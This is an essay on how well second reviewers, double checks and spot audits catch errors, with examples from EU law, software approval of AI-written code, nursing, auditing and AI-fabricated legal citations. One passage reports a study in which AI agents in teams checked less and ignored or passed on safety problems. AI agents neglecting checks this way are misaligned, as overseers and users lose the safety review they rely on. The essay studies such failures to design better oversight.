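Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires four-eyes review for remote biometric identification, in which software recognises people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed it to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

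Face matching needs a second person because strangers' faces are hard to compare. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), Australian passport officers compared people standing in front of them with photographs, and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. If two such officers judged independently and both had to agree, they would accept about 2% of false matches. They would also wrongly reject more true matches, 19% if each officer alone rejected 10%.

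The 2% is optimistic, though. The software proposes a match because two faces look alike, so its false matches will often be close lookalikes, and a face that fools one officer is likely to fool the next. Both officers may also expect a match because they know the software has proposed one.

The Act requires separate verification but doesn't explicitly say that the second person must not know the first one's answer. According to its introductory text, one of the two can be the person operating the system, and an automatic entry in the system's logs can be enough to record their verifications. Those logs have to identify the people involved. A record of two names and two clicks would show who was responsible, but not whether the second person had looked before clicking. A stricter version could hide the first answer until the second person has given theirs, and occasionally show both of them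 a pair of faces known to be different.

The two-person requirement in Article 14(5) does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Police forces and border agencies are among the most likely users of this technology, so the requirement's practical reach will depend on how often governments use this exception.

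### A second approver for AI-written code

Software teams have practised a form of maker-checker for years. A programmer proposes a change, called a pull request, and many teams require a colleague to approve it before it goes into the product. AI coding agents created a loophole, because a programmer could ask an agent to write a change and then approve it as if a colleague had written it.

GitHub, the largest host of software projects, closed this loophole when it introduced its Copilot coding agent in May 2025. If a project requires approvals, someone other than the person who asked Copilot for the change must approve it. Under this rule, the maker is the person who gave the instruction, not Copilot.

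Other organisations could adopt the same rule in a sentence. A lawyer who prompted the AI, or pasted its text into the brief, could not be the second approver. The rule would have to cover late edits too. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Matthew Reeves added ChatGPT's citations to the motions while he was supervising them. Under a rule like GitHub's, his additions would have made him a maker, and somebody else would have had to check them.

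Requiring a colleague's review guarantees only an approval. The colleague may run the code and try to break it, or glance at it and approve it. With code, unlike briefs, a team can also require automated tests to pass first. Tests can't show that the program does what the customer wanted, but they run even when the reviewer is too busy to read the code.

### Software as the second reviewer

Software is an appealing choice for the second review because it doesn't get tired or assume that a colleague has already looked. Black, who works for a legal software company, surveys the citation checkers on sale. Some mainly look for cases that don't exist. LawDroid CiteCheck AI compares the citations in a document with public databases and marks valid and invalid cases in different colours, and BrentWorks CiteSentinel does a similar job from $19.99 a document. Others go further, such as BriefCatch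 RealityCheck, which combines a database lookup with AI analysis meant to find misquotations, inaccurate accounts of rulings and subtler distortions of real cases.

Black gives no detection rates for any of them, but the lookup is probably more reliable than the analysis. A hurried lawyer may think a green mark means that the case supports the claim, when it may show only that the case exists.

How much a software checker adds depends on what the lawyer missed. Imagine a brief with two hallucinated citations, three invented quotations and five misused sources. Software that can look up cases and compare quotations, but can't judge whether a source supports a claim, will find the first five errors. That is a big improvement if the lawyer skipped the lookups, but the software will find nothing new if the lawyer did them properly and misread some of the cases. It therefore makes sense to run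 the software first, fix what it finds, and save the lawyer's time for reading.

An AI model can attempt that reading as well, but it may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the brief. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. These were test questions rather than legal briefs, and today's models are much better, but the result is a reason not to treat a second model as an independent reviewer. Using the same model again is presumably worse. An AI checker is safer if it has to copy out the passage it relies on, because a person can then compare that passage with the claim.

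Software also can't be the second reviewer where a rule requires a person. Article 14(5) requires two "natural persons", and the court in *Smith v. Polk Co.* read North Carolina's standing order similarly. A firm can still use checking software alongside its two reviewers, as long as they don't review less carefully because of it.

Adding more AI reviewers won't necessarily help, because AI agents can also show something like social loafing. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., November 2026) investigated why teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Putting one agent in charge of safety reliably fixed this, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team. Letting the agents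 talk in a group chat or criticise each other's work was not a reliable fix.

The same remedy may not work as well on people as on AI agents, but it is easy to try. A firm could make one lawyer responsible for confirming every case and quotation, and a second for deciding, from the judgment itself, whether each case supports the claim, instead of asking both to "review the brief". Neither could then assume that the other had already done their check. The firm would lose some of the benefit of having two people look for the same error, so it should ask both lawyers to do the full check separately for the few citations on which the whole argument depends.

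## How many more errors a second check finds

If one nurse finds 66.3% of the errors in a batch of medicines, two nurses who check independently should find 88.6%. When researchers tested this, the pairs found 77.7%.

*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes the experiment, a simulation in which a team at Macquarie University in Sydney planted errors for nurses to find. The team recruited 82 nurses from two children's hospitals for 41 two-hour sessions. In each session, two nurses gave some sets of simulated medicines with a single check and others with an independent double check, where each nurse separately confirmed details such as the drug and the dose. The researchers randomised the order.

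In the raw figures, pairs of nurses had a detection rate 17% higher than single nurses, and the second nurse found about a third of the errors that one nurse would have missed. After adjustment, the gain in detection rate was 11%, and the data were compatible with a gain of 1% to 21%. The second check took an extra 4.96 minutes for each set of medicines.

### Why the pairs fell short

Either social loafing or shared blind spots could account for the whole gap between 77.7% and 88.6%. If working in a pair cut each nurse's detection rate from 66.3% to about 53%, together they would find 77.7% of the errors. They would also find 77.7% if they worked as hard as they do alone but 20% of the errors were invisible to both.

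The results for nurses with different amounts of experience help to distinguish between these explanations. The last column of the table assumes that both nurses detect errors at the rate in the first column.

| Nurses' experience | One nurse | Two nurses | Two nurses, if fully independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| 5 years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |

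Experienced nurses came within four points of the prediction. By the same arithmetic, no more than about 9% of the errors can have been invisible to both checkers. Early-career nurses did no better with a second check. Their rate fell from 73.0% to 67.0%, although that could be due to chance. Blind spots can't explain a drop, because a second checker can only add to what the first one finds. A real drop would mean that the first checker was finding less, and the researchers did observe that early-career nurses found 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

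Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect the planted errors when working in pairs than when working alone. This figure seems to describe each nurse's own performance, since the pairs together found more errors than nurses working alone.

Early-career nurses also did better than experienced nurses when checking alone, perhaps because the steps were less familiar and they followed them more carefully. A law firm therefore shouldn't assume that a partner will compare quotations better than a junior lawyer.

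### Second checks on real wards

The nurses in the simulation overwhelmingly said that independent double checks were not feasible on a busy ward. In an earlier study by Westbrook's team, observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016 while they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses, but the nurses did one for only 36 (1.0%). They did a primed check for 92.5%, as the nurses in the English ward study did, and an incomplete check or none for the other 6.5%.

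A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked compared the doses with the children's medical records. When policy required a double check, there were 72 errors per 100 doses that received it and 71 per 100 that did not. The rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except giving a dose early or late. After adjustment, double-checking was associated with 11% lower odds of an error, but the data were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher odds.

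These results give hospitals little reason to expect much from primed checks. Only 231 doses went without a full double check, which is too few to rule out a modest benefit. There were only 36 independent checks, so the results provide almost no evidence about how well those work.

For the remaining 1,577 doses, mostly lower-risk medicines such as creams and vitamins, nurses could decide whether to ask for a second check. They asked for one on 416 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for these than for the rest. Independent checking can't explain the difference, because only seven of the 416 checks were independent.

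One possible reason is that a nurse who asks for help has a particular doubt, so the colleague knows where to look. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, which fits this explanation. But nurses also asked more often after 6 pm and when they were not doing two things at once, and they may make fewer mistakes in calm conditions whether or not a colleague checks. The researchers adjusted for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances, but had no measure of how careful each nurse was. The results could also understate the benefit if nurses asked about the doses most likely to go wrong.

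If the first explanation is right, a lawyer who asks a colleague about three doubtful citations could benefit more than one who has a colleague initial all 40. But people can only ask about errors they suspect, and AI-written text contains few signs of which citations are false.

Some hospitals have dropped compulsory double checks. Westbrook cites a 2024 study by Leah Konwinski and colleagues of a US children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring these checks for high-risk medicines. Errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase among 4,417 children over 40 months. This is reassuring, but fatal mistakes are so rare that a small rise would be hard to detect even with that many patients.

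The wider evidence on double-checking is limited. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2019) found only 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One of these three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often staff did the checks. None of the 13 measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients. A second systematic review, *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023), found nine studies outside healthcare, including some on proofreading. Two people did not outperform one in any of them.

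Defenders of double-checking say that hospitals use it too widely. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* says that only two of the studies in Koyama's review tested checks reserved for the most dangerous medicines, and argues that a few well-placed independent checks would probably work much better than a large number. The objection is reasonable, because nurses who double-check nearly everything have little time to do it properly. But the benefit of using fewer checks is still a prediction, and the 2026 simulation suggests that even proper independent checks help some people much more than others.

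### Shared work and individual feedback

Laboratory experiments can show whether people in pairs skip checks or do them less well. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant. One of their three tasks was to compare an automated system's decisions with the raw data. People with sole responsibility fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 decisions, while those who believed a partner was checking the same decisions fully checked 85.

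Two people in the shared condition together covered 125 decisions, not significantly more than one person working alone. If neither had eased off and they had chosen independently which decisions to check, they would have covered about 137. As the session went on, people working alone checked slightly more and people with a partner slightly less, so the gap between them grew.

The automation never failed in that experiment, so it could not show how many errors people miss when they loaf. Dietlind Cymek measured this in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). People who shared the monitoring and expected feedback only on their team's performance individually found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and together they found no more than one person did. In pairs who expected individual feedback, each person checked about as much and found about as many failures as someone working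 alone, so the second person was useful.

A firm could easily copy this. Two sets of initials on a brief show only a team result, because nobody can tell who found what. If reviewers list faults separately before they talk, the firm can later tell each of them how many they found and missed. The participants in Cymek's experiment received no feedback until the end, so expecting it was enough to change their behaviour. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, also found that accountability could make people more accurate in a routine error-checking task and lead them to spend more time on it.

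It is less clear how long the effect would last. A person who expects feedback in an hour may work harder than one who has signed briefs for two years without getting any.

### What the second person can see

The people in the chemical plant simulation worked at the same time, whereas document reviewers usually work one after the other. Cymek and Manzey tested sequential checking in 2022, again with a simulated chemical process. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), neither person reduced their effort when the second could not see the first one's results. When the second person could see them and the first was very reliable, the second checked much less and missed more defects. Pairs still found more defects than people working alone in both versions.

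Cymek then tried a task without distractions. People searched 320 blurred images, made to resemble breast X-rays, for the letter E while ignoring the letter F. Only a tenth of the images contained an E. People working alone found 39.8% of them, so two people working alone should find roughly 64% between them. A first and a second inspector, neither of whom saw the other's marks, together found 70.9%. These partners never worked together. Cymek told them that their computers were connected, and combined their results afterwards. This is a fair test of how belief in a partner affects effort, but it leaves out how real colleagues affect each other.

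In a second version, the second inspectors saw marks they thought came from a partner. The marks were correct for the first 240 images and then stopped, as if the partner had become tired. Second inspectors spent about seven seconds on each image, compared with nearly nine for first inspectors. The second inspectors found about as many of the unmarked letters as people working alone did, and the pairs again did much better than one person. Second inspectors raised fewer false alarms than people working alone, but the pairs as a whole raised more. Cymek concluded that neither version was clearly superior.

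These results suggest that a second check can be useful, even when it is primed. Loafing was worst when people had other tasks to do and a very good partner. Cymek also summarises an experiment in which people looked for errors in a document, which is closer to reviewing a brief. Those who followed a highly reliable colleague spent less time and missed more errors, but those who followed a less reliable one did not. A second lawyer who reads a tidy log by a respected partner is in the same position as those who followed the highly reliable colleague, and usually has other work waiting.

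Checking together seems to be worse than checking separately. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to look for misrouted trains in a 32-minute simulation. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who collaborated. This supports counting a joint session as one check, as the law firm in the earlier example would. But the result comes from a short simulation, and two lawyers who discuss a difficult judgment may notice things that two people watching trains would not.

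### Getting people to do the second check

A rule that requires independence has no effect if people don't follow it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip second checks and what persuades them to do more. Nurses skipped checks when they were busy or interrupted, when no colleague was free, or when the risk seemed low. Junior nurses were sometimes reluctant to question senior ones, and nurses checked less when they trusted their colleagues more. That trust may be deserved, but it reduces checking where loafing is most likely.

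Interruptions made no measurable difference to accuracy in the rail simulation. This is consistent with the findings on nurses, because an interruption may prevent a check from happening without making completed checks less accurate.

At one British children's hospital, staff double-checked most steps at least 90% of the time, but independently calculated the dose in fewer than a third of cases. Calculating a dose takes more time and thought than reading a label, so staff with patients waiting have more reason to skip it. Lawyers who look up every case but don't read any of them are also skipping the slower check.

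Only four of the studies tested ways to increase double-checking. Training combined with visual reminders and tools for co-signing helped, as did continuing feedback and audits based on barcode scans. Zhao and colleagues call the evaluations limited and inconsistent. They also warn that researchers often count a check as done when the paperwork shows a second signature, so reminders can appear to work because they produce more signatures, even if the second nurse checks no more carefully than before.

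Automation can remove some of the work. Nurses at two Dutch hospitals said that barcode systems completed five of the seven checking steps, which made the other two easier to fit in. In the Sydney study, however, nurses using electronic medication charts were less likely to do a required double check than those using paper. The researchers suspected that having two people log in took longer than signing a paper chart. A firm that builds its four-eyes rule into software should time the second person's part.

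### Two people can agree to cheat

Maker-checker deters fraud partly because a dishonest person may have to recruit a colleague, but experiments suggest that this can be easy.

Weisel and Shalvi, in *Corrupt Collaboration*, had pairs of students in Germany roll dice in private. The first player reported a number, and the second saw it before rolling and reporting their own. If the numbers matched, both players received that many euros; otherwise, neither got anything. Honest pairs would report a match in 16.7% of rounds, but these pairs reported matches in 81.5%, and half of the second players reported a match in all 20 rounds. Students who played both parts alone reported matches in 54.9% of rounds, so having a partner made people lie more.

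People lied less when the second player received a flat €1 per round regardless of the result. Matches fell to about 42%, which is still well above the honest rate because some people lied purely for their partner's benefit. A firm can apply this by choosing a second reviewer who gains nothing from filing the brief on time. Two lawyers on the same case share a deadline and often a bonus, so both may be happy to sign without reading.

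Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested the two-person rule in a bribery game. A briber offered money to either one official or two, and a corrupt deal harmed other participants or reduced a donation to charity. Two officials had to agree, and if they still disagreed after exchanging messages for a minute, the honest choice applied.

Pairs of officials completed more corrupt deals than single officials did, even though either member of a pair could veto a deal. If each official alone would accept half of the bribes, two deciding independently would both accept only a quarter, so the veto should have reduced corruption. But the officials could talk to each other before the final decision, so their votes were far from independent. Their messages show that arguments about profit crowded out concern for the people harmed.

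Requiring two people to make the briber's decisions did not affect bribes in a single round but reduced them when the game was repeated.

Players in these games could earn money by misreporting a die roll, and nobody could catch them. A lawyer who signs falsely, by contrast, saves a few hours and risks a career. Banks record both logins and can investigate later, so the experiments don't overturn the case for splitting payment duties between two employees. But they do weaken the idea that two signatures are twice as trustworthy as one. If both people benefit from skipping a check and expect nobody to look at it again, the second person may only make the first feel better about skipping it.

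### What carries over to AI-written text

Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing one reviewer with two on text written by a language model. In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that people working with AI may loaf by accepting its recommendations without analysing them. For now, the best guide is to ask which parts of a reviewer's job resemble the tasks in the existing experiments.

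*What are we doing when we double check?* (Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach, 2020) distinguishes checks from plausibility reviews. A check compares information from two sources, such as the name on a bottle and the name on a prescription. In a plausibility review, the reviewer uses their own knowledge to judge whether something makes sense. For example, a nurse can notice that a prescription specifies the wrong fluid for diluting a drug, even if the bottle matches the prescription.

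Looking up a citation or comparing a quotation with the original is a check in this sense. Deciding whether a judgment supports the argument in a brief also involves comparing two texts, but it is closer to a plausibility review because the lawyer needs legal knowledge to do it.

In an experiment, Douglass and colleagues gave 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses a scenario with two planted errors. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* reports that 54% of the pairs using a single check noticed that a vial contained the wrong drug, compared with all of the pairs using a double check. Detection of an incorrect dose for the patient's weight rose from 9% with a single check to 33% with a double check.

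Pfeiffer and colleagues point out that nurses could find the wrong vial by comparing labels but needed their own knowledge to find the wrong dose. A second nurse helped with both errors, but two-thirds of the pairs still missed the wrong dose. Each group had only 21 or 22 pairs, so these percentages are imprecise. Participants in the rail simulation were likewise more accurate at matching information than at tasks that required them to analyse and combine it.

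The experiments therefore apply best to hallucinated citations and invented quotations, where a firm least needs a second lawyer because software can look up cases and compare wording. A second person would be most valuable for finding misused sources, but the evidence is thinnest there. A second nurse found about a third of the missed medication errors, but it would be risky to assume that a second lawyer finds the same share of the misused sources that the first one missed.

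Independence may also matter differently for the two tasks. Pfeiffer and colleagues argue that a comparison is never fully independent, because the checker has to read both pieces of information. For plausibility reviews they consider independence unimportant and instead recommend a quiet place without interruptions. The advice about quiet is sound, but dismissing independence seems too strong for legal work. A lawyer who has just read a partner's note that a case "supports the claim" will find it harder to conclude that it doesn't.

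Pfeiffer and colleagues also doubt that people can switch quickly between mechanical checking and critical thinking. They cite an experiment in which nurses found no more errors in clinical decisions when their checklist included a question meant to prompt critical thinking. A law firm could therefore have its lawyers finish comparing quotations first and judge the arguments afterwards, preferably on another day.

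AI-written text may also contain fewer errors than the material in these experiments. The nurses in the 2026 simulation had 640 chances to detect an error in 1,160 doses, whereas a good AI model may produce several briefs in a row without errors. Cymek notes that people tend to miss more targets, such as tumours or knives in luggage, when the targets are rare. Two reviewers who have stopped expecting errors could therefore do much worse than the nurses.

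The closest stand-in for reviewing a machine's work is *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), an experiment in which 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects. They worked either alone or after a robot that had supposedly inspected the boards first and marked what it found. The robot's marks covered 91 of the 96 defects, and the five it missed were all in the last quarter of the session. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while students working alone found 4.2.

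Both groups uncovered about the same area of the boards in about the same time, so the students with the robot had not skipped the check. But their detection rate fell from about 85% to 66%. A verification log that recorded only what a reviewer opened, and for how long, would have looked equally good for both groups.

A lawyer who reads a brief after citation software has marked the faulty cases is in much the same position as those students. That is no reason to stop using the software, since the robot and a student together found about 98% of the defects, while students working alone found about 80%. But the experiment involved only five missed defects, and a robot that marks cracks is quite different from a model that writes persuasive legal arguments. When an AI model misreads a case, it also gives a fluent explanation of why its reading is right. None of these experiments tested whether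 a second person is any less likely than the first to be persuaded by such an explanation.

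## Spot audits: what a sample of finished work can show

A spot audit re-checks a random sample of finished work. It takes far less reading than a second review, which covers every brief before the firm files it, but it comes too late to keep an error out of a brief. Because the sample is random, the firm can use the results to estimate how well its lawyers handled the briefs that nobody audited.

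### Auditing the output or the review

An auditor can examine the output by opening the cited cases and deciding whether the citations are right. To find out whether anyone checked the citations, the auditor can examine the review by comparing the log with the sources, looking at database access records or asking the reviewer to explain a few citations.

An audit of the output and an audit of the review can give different results. William Cranford of Butler Snow, the firm in *Johnson v. Dunn*, did not normally check citations that his supervisors had added. The firm later found no other fabricated citations in the group's filings, so those filings would pass an audit of the output on that point, but some would presumably fail an audit of the review.

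A firm that only wants to know whether clients can rely on its briefs should audit the output. If it also wants to know whether its review rule works, it has to audit the review, because a good AI model can produce clean briefs for months while nobody checks them.

The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, mainly checks how auditors reviewed a company's accounts. Its inspectors read the working papers for selected parts of the audit and interview the auditors. Its most serious kind of finding, a Part I.A deficiency, means the auditors issued their opinion without enough evidence to support it. The accounts may still be correct, just as an unchecked citation may be real.

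### Random and risk-based selection

In a random sample, every filing is equally likely to be chosen. The auditor can number the year's filings and have a computer draw from the list at random. In a risk-based selection, the auditor picks the filings that seem most likely to contain faults, such as those a lawyer finished late at night or wrote with a new AI tool.

The PCAOB uses both methods. According to its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), it reviewed parts of more than 800 audits at 171 firms in 2024. At the large firms it inspects annually, it chose some audits at random and others because they looked risky, such as when the company had just merged with another. A separate team looked at emerging problems, such as companies' use of AI. The firms had no say in the selection.

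| Share of inspected audits | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection, any deficiency | 67% | 76% |
| Risk-based selection, any deficiency | 67% | 74% |
| Random selection, serious (Part I.A) deficiency | 39% | 19% |
| Risk-based selection, serious (Part I.A) deficiency | 40% | 37% |

Risk-based selection saves time only if the auditor is good at guessing where the faults are. In 2024 the PCAOB's inspectors expected to report serious deficiencies in nearly twice the share of their risk-based picks as of their random ones. In 2023 choosing every audit at random would have worked almost as well. Some of the 2024 gap could reflect which firms were in each group, because smaller audit firms do much worse than the largest ones.

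Only the random picks can show how common faults are. If an auditor reads briefs by the three lawyers she trusts least and finds faults in 37% of them, the firm can't conclude that 37% of its briefs are faulty. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ) similarly warns in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that inspection results may not represent a firm's audits overall. The CAQ speaks for the audit industry, which would like people to give bad results less weight, but its statistical point is correct.

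Random picks also show how well the auditor judges risk, as in the 2023 figures. That check could become more important at the PCAOB. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that the chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to use each firm's internal assessments to identify risky clients. This would lead them quickly to problems the firm knows about and is willing to admit. But if a firm has overlooked a problem with a client, or wants to hide it, the firm will rate that client as safe, and inspectors are then likely to pick the client only through a random draw.

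### How many filings to sample

Let *u* be the share of filings that nobody checked. A filing drawn at random is a checked one with probability 1 − *u*, and all *n* filings in a sample are checked ones with probability (1 − *u*)ⁿ. So

chance of drawing at least one unchecked filing = 1 − (1 − *u*)ⁿ

If 5% of filings were never checked, an auditor needs to sample 59 filings to have at least a 95% chance of including an unchecked one. A sample of 58 gives a 94.9% chance, and a sample of 59 gives a 95.2% chance.

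The sample size hardly depends on how much the organisation produces. A company with a million documents also needs 59. The imaginary law firm, with 1,000 briefs a year, needs 57, because each time the auditor removes a brief that had been checked from a small pile, the share of unchecked briefs in the rest rises slightly.

An auditor may draw an unchecked filing and fail to recognise that the check was skipped. If the auditor recognises this with probability *a*, the chance of discovering a skipped check in any one filing drawn is *u* × *a*, which replaces *u* in the formula. The table gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance of discovering at least one skipped check.

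| Share of filings never checked | Auditor recognises all of them | Auditor recognises 70% | Auditor recognises 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 20 | 149 |
| 10% | 29 | 42 | 299 |
| 5% | 59 | 85 | 598 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 | 2,995 |

The last column is for an auditor who looks for skipped checks by examining only the output. If one unchecked brief in ten contains a bad citation, the other nine look exactly like checked ones. At a 5% rate of skipped checks, the auditor would need to sample 598 filings, or 450 if the firm has only 1,000. Even then, a bad citation might be an honest error. Auditing the logs and access records takes a much smaller sample, if skipped checks leave traces in them.

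An auditor can also save time by checking only part of each filing. If a lawyer skipped the whole brief, any log entry may reveal it. If the lawyer checked the first 30 citations and skipped the last ten, a random sample of five will include at least one skipped citation 78% of the time. An auditor who always checked the first five would never find one. The PCAOB similarly varies which routine areas of an audit it inspects from year to year, and in 2024 it found deficiencies in 10% of the less usual areas it chose.

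A sample big enough to discover a problem is often too small to show how common it is. Suppose the auditor finds one unchecked filing in a sample of 59. The best estimate is that 1.7% of all filings went unchecked, but the true share could plausibly be anything from under 0.1% to about 9%. The firm knows that it has a problem, but not whether one lawyer slipped once or filings often go unchecked.

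If the auditor finds no unchecked filings, the same formula gives an upper limit on their share. If 5% or more of the filings were unchecked, a sample of 59 would miss them all less than 5% of the time, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the share is below 5%. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the sample size.

### The Butler Snow review

The law firm Butler Snow searched for more fabrications after a judge challenged five citations in two of its motions. By the time of the hearing, it had looked at nine filings from three other cases. It then extended the search to everything the lawyers on the case had filed in Alabama's federal courts and the regional appeals court since 1 April 2023. According to the sanctions order from the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, this covered 52 dockets, 40 of which contained citations to check.

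Butler Snow's own lawyers examined every citation in those 40 dockets. The firm also paid another law firm, Morgan Lewis, to verify them again. Twenty-eight Morgan Lewis lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings. They found no further fabricated citations, and every real source had at least some connection to the point it was cited for.

If these 2,400 citations were a random sample, the rule of three would put the fabrication rate at no more than 3 ÷ 2,400, or 0.125%, which is one citation in 800. But this calculation treats each citation as independent, and fabricated citations tend to come in groups. Four of the five in *Johnson v. Dunn* were in the same motion, because a lawyer who trusts a chatbot for one citation will probably trust it for the next. Counting filings is safer. Finding no fabrications in 330 filings gives an upper limit of about 0.9% of filings. If errors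 cluster by case, the sample is only 40 dockets and the limit is about 7%.

The five known fabrications show that counting citations is too optimistic. They came from the same lawyers, court and period as the rest, and adding them back gives a rate of about 0.2% of citations, which is above the 0.125% limit. The rate for filings is two bad motions in about 330, or 0.6%, which is within the 0.9% limit.

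However, the firm reviewed every filing from a small group of lawyers, not a random sample. It chose the group because one of them had been caught. The result for that group has no sampling error, so it is stronger than the limits suggest. It is very weak evidence about the rest of the firm, which has more than 400 lawyers according to Artigliere (2025), in *When AI Policies Fail*. The others might well be more careful than the lawyer who was caught, but nobody checked their work.

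The dates of the filings also make the result look better than it should. Matthew Reeves, who added the fabricated citations, told the court that he had used AI products since about March 2024. Nearly a year of the filings came before that, so his use of AI could not have affected them. An auditor who wants to know how often AI-assisted work goes wrong should sample only AI-assisted work.

The reviewers may also have missed something. A team of 28 lawyers would rarely overlook a case that doesn't exist, particularly after another team had examined the same citations. Misused sources are harder to catch, and the test that Morgan Lewis reported was lenient, because a case on the right subject would still "bear on" the point even if it decided the opposite. The review is therefore good evidence that these lawyers' other filings contained no hallucinated citations, but much weaker evidence that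 every source supported the claim it was cited for.

### An audit ordered by a court

Butler Snow volunteered for its review, but a federal judge in Mississippi ordered one in *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, an age discrimination case (Perez, 2025, *Miss. Attys Sanctioned Over AI Misuse In Age Bias Case*). A junior associate had used the chatbot Grok for a brief that cited one nonexistent case and misrepresented three others (LexBlog).

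*Lazy and Sanctioned* (dwlangham, 2025) quotes the terms of Judge Aycock's order of 19 December 2025. The firm had to audit every substantive filing the associate had signed since she became an associate there. Its report to the court had to list each of her cases, any fictitious citations or misrepresented rulings, and what the firm had done to correct them. The associate and the two partners each had to certify under oath that they had reviewed all the filings, even though the firm had dissolved in November.

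This is a narrow form of risk-based selection, and it makes sense as a clean-up. The firm's own search had found ten cases with unverified or inaccurate citations, so checking only a random sample of the associate's work would have left known types of error in place. The order also covers misrepresented rulings, so looking up the citations was not enough. But the audit did not cover briefs the partners had filed without her, although one of them had signed the *Billups* brief without reading the cases it cited.

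The obvious weakness is that the lawyers were auditing themselves. They had almost six weeks to prepare, yet one partner was still learning of new cases on the morning of the hearing. The judge could test what the firm told her because she knew of at least five other affected cases in her district. A judge without such knowledge could ask a clerk to sample a few filings that the report lists as clean and look up their citations.

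### Acceptance sampling in factories

Factories have used samples to decide what to release for about a century. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed much of the method in the 1920s at Bell Telephone Laboratories, whose parent company bought and made telephone equipment in huge quantities. In acceptance sampling, an inspector draws a random sample from each batch and counts the defective items. If the count is within a set limit, the factory accepts the batch. Otherwise, under Dodge and Romig's scheme, inspectors examine the whole batch and replace the defective items.

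This limits the average share of shipped items that are defective, no matter how bad the batches are. Good batches have few defects to let through, and nearly every terrible batch fails the sample and gets a full inspection. The worst results come from mediocre batches that often pass. With batches of 1,000, a sample of 59 and no defects allowed, the long-run average share of shipped items that are defective is at most about 0.6%. It reaches that level when about 1.7% of items are defective before inspection.

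The ceiling exists only because the factory holds each batch until the inspector finishes. A law firm can't hold a year's briefs, but a company that uses AI to write 1,000 product descriptions could keep them off its website until somebody checks a sample. When people produce AI output in bulk and don't need it immediately, checking a sample before release is better than auditing afterwards, and it takes no more reading unless the batch fails.

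ISO 2859, an international standard for acceptance sampling, includes rules for changing the strictness of inspection. For batches of 1,000 and a quality limit of 1% defective, the normal plan is to draw 80 items and accept the batch if at most two are defective. A batch with 1% defective passes about 96% of the time, but one with 5% defective still passes about 22% of the time. The tightened plan allows at most one defective item among the 80, so a batch with 5% defective passes about 8% of the time.

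Under the 1999 edition of the standard's first part, inspectors switch to the tightened plan when two out of five consecutive batches fail, and return to the normal plan after five batches in a row pass. If five batches fail under the tightened plan, inspection stops until the producer fixes the process. After a long run of good results, inspectors may draw only 32 items if production is steady, but they must stop using this smaller sample if a batch fails.

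A firm could apply the same rules to its lawyers or its AI tools. For instance, it could audit five briefs a month from each practice group, double the number after two bad months out of five, and stop using the tool if the results don't improve. The numbers matter less than setting them beforehand, since a manager who has just received an embarrassing audit result will be tempted to call it a fluke.

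### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has adopted a looser version of this approach for AI-issued prescriptions. In a one-year pilot that began in October 2026, the company Nolla Health lets an AI system prescribe creams and other topical acne treatments to adults who have not visited a doctor. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. In the first, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second, the system issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards each day. In the third, physicians review a sample each week.

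*Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the first stage of review covers 100 prescriptions and the second runs to the 500th. ASCO AI in Oncology describes the stages by number of patients instead. Neither account mentions a score that the system must reach before the review loosens. A factory following ISO 2859 would relax inspection because recent results were good, whereas a count of 500 measures only how much the system has been used.

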